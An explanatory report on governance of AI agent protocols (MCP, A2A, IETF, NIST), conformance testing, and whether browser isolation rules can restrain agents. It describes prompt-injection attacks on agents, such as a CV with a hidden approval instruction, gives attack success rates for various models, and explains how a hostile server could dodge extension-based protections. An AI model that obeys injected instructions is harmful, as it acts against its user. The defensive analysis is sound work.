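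Google gave A2A to the Linux Foundation in June 2025, and the project joined the Agentic AI Foundation in August 2026. It has its own steering committee, which responded to Lotfi and colleagues' report. Both projects publish specifications that anyone may use. A developer who ignores a "MUST" is no longer following the specification but doesn't break any law.

### The IETF, the W3C and NIST

The IETF is still deciding what agent work to take on. In March 2026 it held a session to compare agent projects at several organisations, according to the Internet Society's *Coordinating Agent To Agent List of efforts (catalist)*. On 23 July it held another session to discuss whether to form a working group. The IETF's *Minutes — Agent Communication Protocols (agentproto) BoF* record strong support for a group but not for its proposed scope, so the chairs returned the scope to the mailing list for discussion.

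The proposed group could overlap with both existing protocols. The IETF's *Agent Communication Protocols*, the request for the meeting, describes a protocol for long-lived sessions between agents, or between agents and tools. An earlier draft charter, which Raggett (2026) quoted on a W3C mailing list in January, would have started from protocols such as A2A. For now, the IETF influences agents mostly through older standards that MCP has adopted, such as OAuth.

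At the W3C, WebMCP is still only a community group's draft.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) launched an AI Agent Standards Initiative on 17 February 2026. NIST asked for comments on agent security by 9 March and on a paper about agents' identity and permissions by 2 April, according to the National Law Review's *NIST's AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026). That paper outlines a possible project to show how organisations can identify and authorise agents, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Releases Concept Paper on AI Agent Identity, Authorization Controls*. The law firm Pillsbury notes that NIST's work isn't binding but often influences what regulators expect and what government buyers ask for.

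### One proposal from submission to release

MCP's July 2026 release added an issuer check that the IETF had published in 2022 in *RFC 9207*, by Meyer zu Selhausen and Fett. The check prevents mix-up attacks, which researchers had known about since 2016.

Anyone who wants to change the Model Context Protocol (MCP) writes a Specification Enhancement Proposal (SEP). The current *SEP Guidelines* require each proposal to have a sponsor, normally a working group, and a working prototype. The Core Maintainers then accept it, reject it or send it back. An accepted proposal becomes final once its specification text and a complete implementation are ready, along with a test for most technical changes. A proposal that still has no sponsor after 180 days becomes dormant.

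Emily Lauber, a product manager at Microsoft, wrote the issuer proposal, and Paul Carleton, a Core Maintainer at Anthropic, sponsored it. The acceptance and merge dates below come from *MCP SEP-2468*, a summary on a developers' site.

| Date in 2026 | Step |
|---|---|
| 25 March | Lauber submits the proposal |
| 5 May | The Core Maintainers accept it |
| 17 May | The maintainers merge it |
| 22 May | Carleton adds tests for the client rules that still lacked them |
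| 9 June | A developer drafts support for it in the TypeScript development kit |
| 28 July | MCP's new version includes it |

Four months is fast for the web, but the maintainers were adopting a remedy that already existed. Lauber explained in *Recommend Issuer (iss) Parameter in MCP Auth Responses* (2026) that sending the issuer name stayed optional because many authorization servers did not yet do it. Lauber rejected the other known defence, a separate return address for each authorization server, because a client's metadata document is a fixed file that cannot list every server in advance.

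In the slides *Mix Up Attacks in MCP*, Lauber proposed making the name compulsory. The next release that could do so is due on 30 March 2027, a date that replaced an earlier target of December 2026 on the Model Context Protocol roadmap. Releases will then come every six months. According to a November post on the Model Context Protocol blog, a proposal must be final two and a half months before a release or wait for the next one. In the last month before a release, the Core Maintainers can still admit a critical security fix by a vote of the whole group.

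### What happens to software that fails the tests

Most developers build MCP clients and servers with a software development kit (SDK), a library that handles the protocol for them. The MCP project tests its official SDKs and puts each in one of three tiers, according to the Model Context Protocol's *SDK Tiers*.

| Requirement | Tier 1 | Tier 2 | Tier 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests passed | 100% | 80% | No minimum |
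| Support for new features | Before the release | Within six months | No deadline |
| Critical bugs fixed | Within 7 days | Within two weeks | No deadline |
| May drop a tier after four weeks if | Any test fails | More than 20% of tests fail | Does not apply |

In an audit on 19 August 2026, the official PHP SDK passed all 67 server tests but only 10 of 50 client tests. It failed 38 of the 39 client tests for authorization and lacked features including issuer checks. The SDK's developers had already listed these failures publicly, according to the Model Context Protocol's *SDK Tier Target (SEP-1730)*. The SDK stayed in Tier 3, and developers can still use it. The Model Context Protocol blog reported that the Ruby SDK passed every test and reached Tier 1.

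Tiers give SDK developers a reason to improve, and the tests make the specification less ambiguous. Before the Model Context Protocol project required a test for new technical rules, two SDKs could both claim to comply and still behave differently. But a passing score can hide important gaps:

- If an SDK ignores a recommendation, the test produces a warning instead of a failure.
- Some rules have no test. Carleton, posting as pcarleton (2026), in *feat(sep-2468): cover the remaining untested traceability rows*, left out both issuer rules for authorization servers because the test suite could not yet complete a login with one.
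- The tests cover only behaviour that another program can observe. They cannot show whether a host asked the user for consent before calling a tool, or whether the user could understand the question.

Anyone can run the tests on their own software, but a good result does not certify it. The developers of one independent server ran them in August 2026, and *Conformance evidence* describes the result as "reproducible evidence, not certification". A community group at the OpenID Foundation (2026), which develops login standards, has proposed an event where companies would show that their MCP clients, gateways and servers can work together to apply a company's access rules. The event would show what is possible but would not certify every product a company sells.

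MCP's public registry supplies its listings to clients and other registries, according to the Model Context Protocol's *Update on the Next MCP Protocol Release*. When the registry opened in September 2025, it relied on people to report servers that contained malicious code or impersonated someone else, and its maintainers could then remove the listing. Removing a listing makes a server harder to find but doesn't uninstall it for users who already have it.

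### Who could switch on a protection for everyone

The makers of the main AI applications have the most direct control, because a host can block any tool call without any change to the server. Anthropic listed over 950 servers in Claude's directory in July 2026, and millions of people used them every day. These companies can also move quickly. ChatGPT, Claude, goose and Visual Studio Code all supported MCP Apps within a month of its release in January, Nalley reported. However, MCP Apps added a feature for users, while a strict security rule would stop some existing servers from working.

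Claude already lets a company's administrators approve a server once, after which employees get access when they first log in. Administrators may know more about the server than employees do. But this approach applies only at companies that choose it, and employees lose a chance to refuse.

SDK maintainers reach more software, but developers have to install the new version and sometimes change their own code. A draft for the TypeScript SDK by mattzcarey (2026), *feat(client,core): RFC 9207 iss parameter validation on authorization responses (SEP-2468)*, added the issuer check but let existing applications, such as Cloudflare's, skip it until their developers updated them. This kept those applications working but left them unprotected in the meantime. In the original proposal, Lauber had expected some of their logins to fail instead.

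SDK maintainers may also disagree with researchers about what needs fixing. In April 2026, the security company OX Security reported that the way MCP starts local servers was a systemic flaw. Anthropic replied that the behavior was intentional and that developers were responsible for checking the commands they passed on. This account comes from Forkast's *The Model Context Protocol Reaches a Security Inflection Point* (2026), an AI-written article, so some details may be wrong.

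Companies that make login software have changed at least one default. The authorization server product from Duende Software (2026) sends the issuer name unless a customer turns this off, so its customers follow MCP's recommendation by default. The name helps only if the client checks it.

A company can place a gateway between its agents and outside servers to apply one rule to its whole workforce, such as blocking a dangerous tool. The July release made this easier by putting the name of the requested tool in an HTTP header, which a gateway can read without opening the rest of the message. But a gateway only controls traffic that passes through it, which usually excludes traffic to servers on an employee's own computer. Cloud providers could include such rules in the services they sell, but there is little public evidence that any has switched one on for all its MCP customers.

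Large companies may eventually force upgrades for their own reasons. According to the Model Context Protocol (MCP) project, some described supporting old versions indefinitely as "corrosive tech debt" at a maintainers' meeting in New York. If the most popular applications stopped accepting an old version, server developers would have to move to one with stronger rules or lose users.

### Should security be in the core protocol?

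People who work on MCP disagree about how much security the core protocol should contain. The Agentic AI Foundation's *MCP Is Growing Up* (2026) argues for a small core because a protocol that tries to handle everything around an agent becomes hard to implement, and existing tools already do some of the work better. Extensions also let developers try an idea before every client and server has to support it. The post still supports strict authorization rules in the core, including the issuer check.

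Tigera's *MCP's Auth Hardening* emphasises that, even after the July release, the specification has no standard way to identify an agent, approve each request separately, pass on a user's authority or record what happened. Tigera sells security software, so it benefits when companies look for these protections elsewhere. But MCP's maintainers agree with part of the criticism. In their November roadmap, they acknowledge that MCP's authorization assumes a person with a browser, although the caller is increasingly an agent acting for someone absent. They plan to work on agents' identities and on DPoP, the existing standard for protecting against stolen tokens.

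A protection left to an extension may be missing, because no SDK tier requires extensions and an SDK can pass every required test without supporting any. The client and server also have to agree to use an extension, and if one side doesn't support it, they normally connect without it. A malicious server could therefore avoid a protection meant to restrain it by claiming not to support it. Rules against hostile servers belong in the core, or in hosts that refuse to connect without them. Extensions are better suited to features such as central approval by administrators, which is useful in a large company but would make little sense for someone using an assistant at home.

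## 2025–2026: Whether rules made for browsers fit language models

Several proposals for restraining agents, from Block's list of recent tool calls to SOPGuard, copy the same-origin policy. Trail of Bits gave the reasoning most openly. Attacks on agentic browsers resemble XSS and CSRF, so it makes sense to extend rules that developers already understand instead of inventing new ones. But similar attacks don't always have the same remedy, and the argument is easier to judge as a series of premises:

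1. An agent handles material from parties that do not trust one another.
2. It is a single program acting for one user.
3. Its requests carry the user's authority, whoever caused them.
4. Browsers had the same three features and became reasonably safe by isolating content according to its source.
5. Agents should therefore isolate content by source too.

The first two premises hold for the email assistant, with one complication. A browser identifies where a page came from by its address, but an email tool delivers messages from hundreds of senders through one MCP server. If the host treated that server as the origin, Alice's bank and Mallory would count as the same party. An agent's boundary has to depend on who wrote the text, but the server may not report that.

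The third premise is true of most current products, but developers could change that. As a short-term measure, Trail of Bits recommends running the agent's web tools in a separate browser without the user's cookies. This would prevent the agent from reading Alice's account pages or acting on them. She would have to log in again whenever she wanted its help there, and would lose much of the convenience of having an agent in her browser.

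The fourth premise causes most of the difficulty. Isolation worked in browsers partly because browsers can tell scripts from ordinary text and track where content came from, most pages don't need private data from other sites, and a few companies made the software that enforced the rules. Agents may lack all of these advantages.

### Instructions and data in one stream

A browser parses a page according to a fixed grammar, so if a search page encodes the `<` in a visitor's search term as `&lt;`, the browser displays the character and does not start a script there.

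SQL injection, a nearly 30-year-old attack on databases, has a similar remedy. Websites send commands to their databases in a language called SQL. If a site pastes a visitor's text directly into a command, an attacker can type text that changes what the command does. The remedy is a parameterised query, in which the site sends the command with a placeholder and supplies the visitor's text separately, so the database never treats that text as a command.

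In December 2025, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argued in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that prompt injection may never have a remedy like the one for SQL injection. In one example, a recruiter asks a model to score a CV in which the candidate has hidden an instruction to approve it. The model predicts each token, a word or part of a word, from all the text so far, and nothing in that process inherently separates the recruiter's request from the CV. David C therefore calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy", whereas programmers can repair an ordinary confused deputy.

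The companies that build models largely agree. OpenAI admitted in December 2025 that prompt injection might never be fully solved, and Google told agent developers in June 2026 that nobody can guarantee safety inside the model itself.

Google describes two ways developers can mark untrusted text to make attacks harder. One puts the text between tags, which an attacker may escape by guessing the closing tag. The other converts the text to Base64, a code that represents data as letters, digits and a few symbols. An attacker can't fake a closing tag inside the code, but the text takes up about a third more space. The model also still has to decode the text, and developers can only tell it not to obey any instructions it finds. Encoding a `<` on a web page is much more reliable because the browser always treats the encoded character as text, not as the start of a tag.

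This comparison is slightly too favorable to browsers. They could always distinguish script from text, but until CSP they gave the site's own script and an attacker's script "equal privilege". A browser can now refuse to run a script that lacks the right nonce, but a model has to read a sentence to use it, and by then the sentence may have influenced it.

### How often injections succeed in late 2026

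Better training has made models much harder to trick. PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach* measures how often attacks succeed while a model does office work, such as analysing a bond portfolio. The attackers' aims include stealing data and installing ransomware. The table shows some of the results.

| Model | Successful attacks | Margin of error (95% confidence) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 2.4% | ±2.2 points |
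| Gemini 4 Argon | 4.3% | ±2.9 points |
| GPT-6 Astra | 7.6% | ±3.8 points |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 10.0% | ±4.2 points |
| Muse Wonder | 15.2% | ±5.1 points |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 50.0% | ±7.1 points |
| Grok 4.5 | 91.4% | ±4.0 points |

PromptArmor is a security company, so it benefits when models look vulnerable. Model developers have the opposite interest and report lower figures. Claude Opus 5 scored 10.0% on FrontierBreach, but no attack on it succeeded in Anthropic's tests of 129 browser scenarios, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. In a test by the security firm Gray Swan, attackers succeeded 2.0% of the time after 15 attempts, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8.

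These results don't contradict one another, because the attacks and tasks differ. Even on Anthropic's own scenarios, no successes in 129 trials is statistically compatible with a true success rate of up to about 2.3%.

GPT-6 Sol resisted 97.13% of indirect injections and GPT-6 Luna resisted 95.80%, according to October figures from OpenAI that 鲍 reported in *OpenAI：GPT-6在面对越狱攻击时表现出更强的抵御能力*. The tests used GPT-Red, an automated attacker that OpenAI also uses to train its models, so an attacker with different methods might succeed more often. In July, OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) explained that the company had built the attacker partly because its latest models already scored close to the maximum on common tests.

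An attack success rate of 2% would be excellent for a spam filter, but it is too high for a trust boundary because attackers can keep trying. If each attempt had an independent 2% chance, an attacker would have about a 64% chance of succeeding at least once in 50 attempts. Real attempts are not independent. VentureBeat reported that 17.8% of single attempts succeeded against the older Claude Opus 4.6 when it used a graphical interface. If those attempts had been independent, success would have been almost certain after 25. The rate was 78.6% after 200, so the model resisted some attacks however often the testers tried. Extra safeguards reduced the 200-attempt rate to 57.1%, and every attack failed in a restricted coding environment.

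The range of results also matters for protocols, because an MCP server can receive calls from an agent running on Gemini 4 Carbon or on Grok 4.5. A protocol's security rules therefore cannot depend on the model resisting injection.

### Limits outside the model

The same-origin policy works even when a script is malicious and the browser does not detect it. A limit on an agent can work the same way, as the data labels that stopped Mallory's email did.

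David C recommends this kind of fixed safeguard and cites a rule from a discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. Under that rule, when a model processes text from someone, its privileges drop to that person's. Mallory has no right to send messages from Alice's account, so an agent loses that right once it has read Mallory's email. Netscape's signed scripts lost their privileges in a similar way.

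Language models mix instructions and data, so browser defences that depend on separating the two, such as encoding text or marking approved scripts, have no reliable equivalent inside a model. Isolation by source can still be used, because ordinary software can enforce it.

It still doesn't prevent every harmful result. A false review might persuade an agent that the cheaper of two hotels has closed, and the agent would book the other one without breaking any rule. The same-origin policy never stopped websites from publishing false information either, but a person reading the review might have checked it. David C advises that a system that can't tolerate the remaining risk may be a poor use for a language model.

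### Agents are useful because they combine sources

People often use an agent to take information from one place and act on it in another. Trail of Bits' proposed rule would prevent much of this by blocking all requests once a conversation contains two or more origins. Under the proposal, a web search counts as several origins and is allowed only in a conversation that has none yet. Taken literally, the rule would let an agent search for hotels but not open any of the results.

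Isolation already keeps some browser agents from reading content that the same-origin policy would allow. Roesner and Kohlbrenner found that the browsers that withheld frames from other origins also withheld frames from the page's own origin.

The web faced a milder version of this problem, and CORS solved it by letting sites make exceptions. But the server that holds the data grants a CORS exception, usually long before anyone needs it. With an agent, the user decides on the spot to combine, for example, a calendar with an airline's timetable, which neither service could have planned for. The exception has to come from the user's request, so the software must either interpret that request or ask the user.

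Still, many combinations are harmless. An agent that compares public prices at two shops has no secret to leak. The danger comes when an agent has private data, untrusted text and a way to send information out all at once, so a rule could block far less than Trail of Bits proposed. Agents that plan around data labels already complete most of their tasks without approvals. The need to combine sources is therefore an argument against only the strictest isolation by source.

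Browser makers have also redesigned features that read across a boundary. When they moved frames into separate processes, they had to rebuild the command that searches a page for a word. Roesner and Kohlbrenner cite this as an example of restoring a useful function without leaking data between processes. A word search is much simpler than an agent, though, and text on the page cannot change what the search does.

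### The origin of a summary

Suppose an agent reads Alice's bank balance and three hotel websites, then writes, "She can afford the Grand." The sentence reveals something about her finances, even though it contains neither the balance nor any phrase from the bank's page. It also depends on the hotel sites, any of which may have contained an injection, so it has no single origin to compare with its destination.

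The cautious approach is to give the sentence all four origins, but as labels accumulate, the agent can soon do very little. SOPGuard and Sightline avoid some of this by estimating which sources the model used, but the boundary then depends on an estimate that may be wrong.

Models are also poor at keeping track of sources. When Roesner and Kohlbrenner asked ChatGPT Atlas to combine two tabs, it told them to open and name each one. After they did, some of its answers still included information from other pages they had visited. Ordinary software would have to store the source labels outside the model.

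The researchers suggest developing a separate agent for each origin. Each agent's output would then have one known source until another program combined the results. This would suit a task such as summarising one website, but it would only postpone the problem for Alice's hotel booking.

This is the most damaging objection to copying the same-origin policy. The policy succeeded because it usually stopped scripts from reading another site's data, so the browser did not have to work out where a new value came from. Netscape tried to track data through a program, using a technique called tainting, but gave up within a year. An agent that combines private sources needs some form of this tracking, and its designers will find little to copy in the history of browsers.

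### Many applications instead of a few browsers

A few companies have made most of the browsers people use, so a small number of decisions could protect almost everyone. Agent applications are more varied, because a developer with access to a model can write the basic loop in a short program. No one can make all of these applications enforce a new rule.

This limits how far protection can spread but doesn't stop it from working. A browser that enforced the same-origin policy protected its own users even while Internet Explorer 3.0 lacked it. The maker of a large host can protect millions of users in the same way.

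Server operators gain less, because a bank cannot assume that every agent that contacts it enforces the same limits. Website operators in 2008 likewise had to plan for the weakest of nine browsers. Roesner and Kohlbrenner found the seven products they tested inconsistent in almost every respect and called for a common standard. Browsers eventually became more alike, but they all had to display the same websites. Agent developers have less reason to agree, because two agents can do the same job with quite different security rules.

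### Adding security after wide adoption

*What Makes for a Successful Protocol?* (Thaler and Aboba, 2008), published by the IETF as RFC 5218, gives some support to the idea of letting agent protocols spread first and securing them later. Its case studies suggest that a protocol succeeds at first if it meets a real need and benefits early users before everyone else has adopted it. Security seemed to matter little at that stage.

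Security becomes more important once a protocol is popular, because popularity attracts attackers. Thaler and Aboba found that a protocol can survive serious flaws if its designers can still change it. The first version of SSH, which people use to log in to remote computers, was flawed but successful. Some early multiplayer games failed because they could not prevent cheating.

MCP spread without authorization rules, but its maintainers have since added them and set up a process for removing weak ones. These changes are encouraging, but they apply only to the protocol's own messages. Prompt injection exploits the model that reads those messages, and a new version of the protocol cannot change how that model works.

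*Planning for Protocol Adoption and Subsequent Transitions* (Thaler, 2017), or RFC 8170, focuses on who has to change and what they gain. One of its cases is Explicit Congestion Notification, which lets routers signal that a network is busy without discarding data. It needed support from the sender, the receiver and the routers between them, and spread slowly after the IETF standardised it in 2001. HTTP/2, a faster version of the web's main protocol, was easier to adopt because a browser and a server could agree to use it and benefit immediately, while others kept the old version.

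Data labels on MCP tools have the same difficulty as congestion notification. Server developers would have to add the labels, but users would benefit only if their host checked them. A host needs no one else's help to limit where its agent can send data. But unlike HTTP/2, such a limit makes the product less convenient, so the host's maker has less reason to add it.

SQL injection shows that security can improve after wide adoption, but in that case it took a decade of breaches. According to David C, researchers first described the attack in the 1990s, but it peaked around 2010, when many websites relied on SQL and few had protected themselves. The breaches led to better defaults, and the flaw is now rare on websites. David C fears a similar wave of breaches if developers add AI to most applications without planning for prompt injection.

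Recovery could also be harder this time. Programmers could adopt parameterised queries without giving up anything their sites did before. Limits on agents stop some legitimate tasks, and people will come to depend on more of those tasks with every year of unrestricted use. Mozilla abandoned its safer cookie default because of the same kind of disruption.
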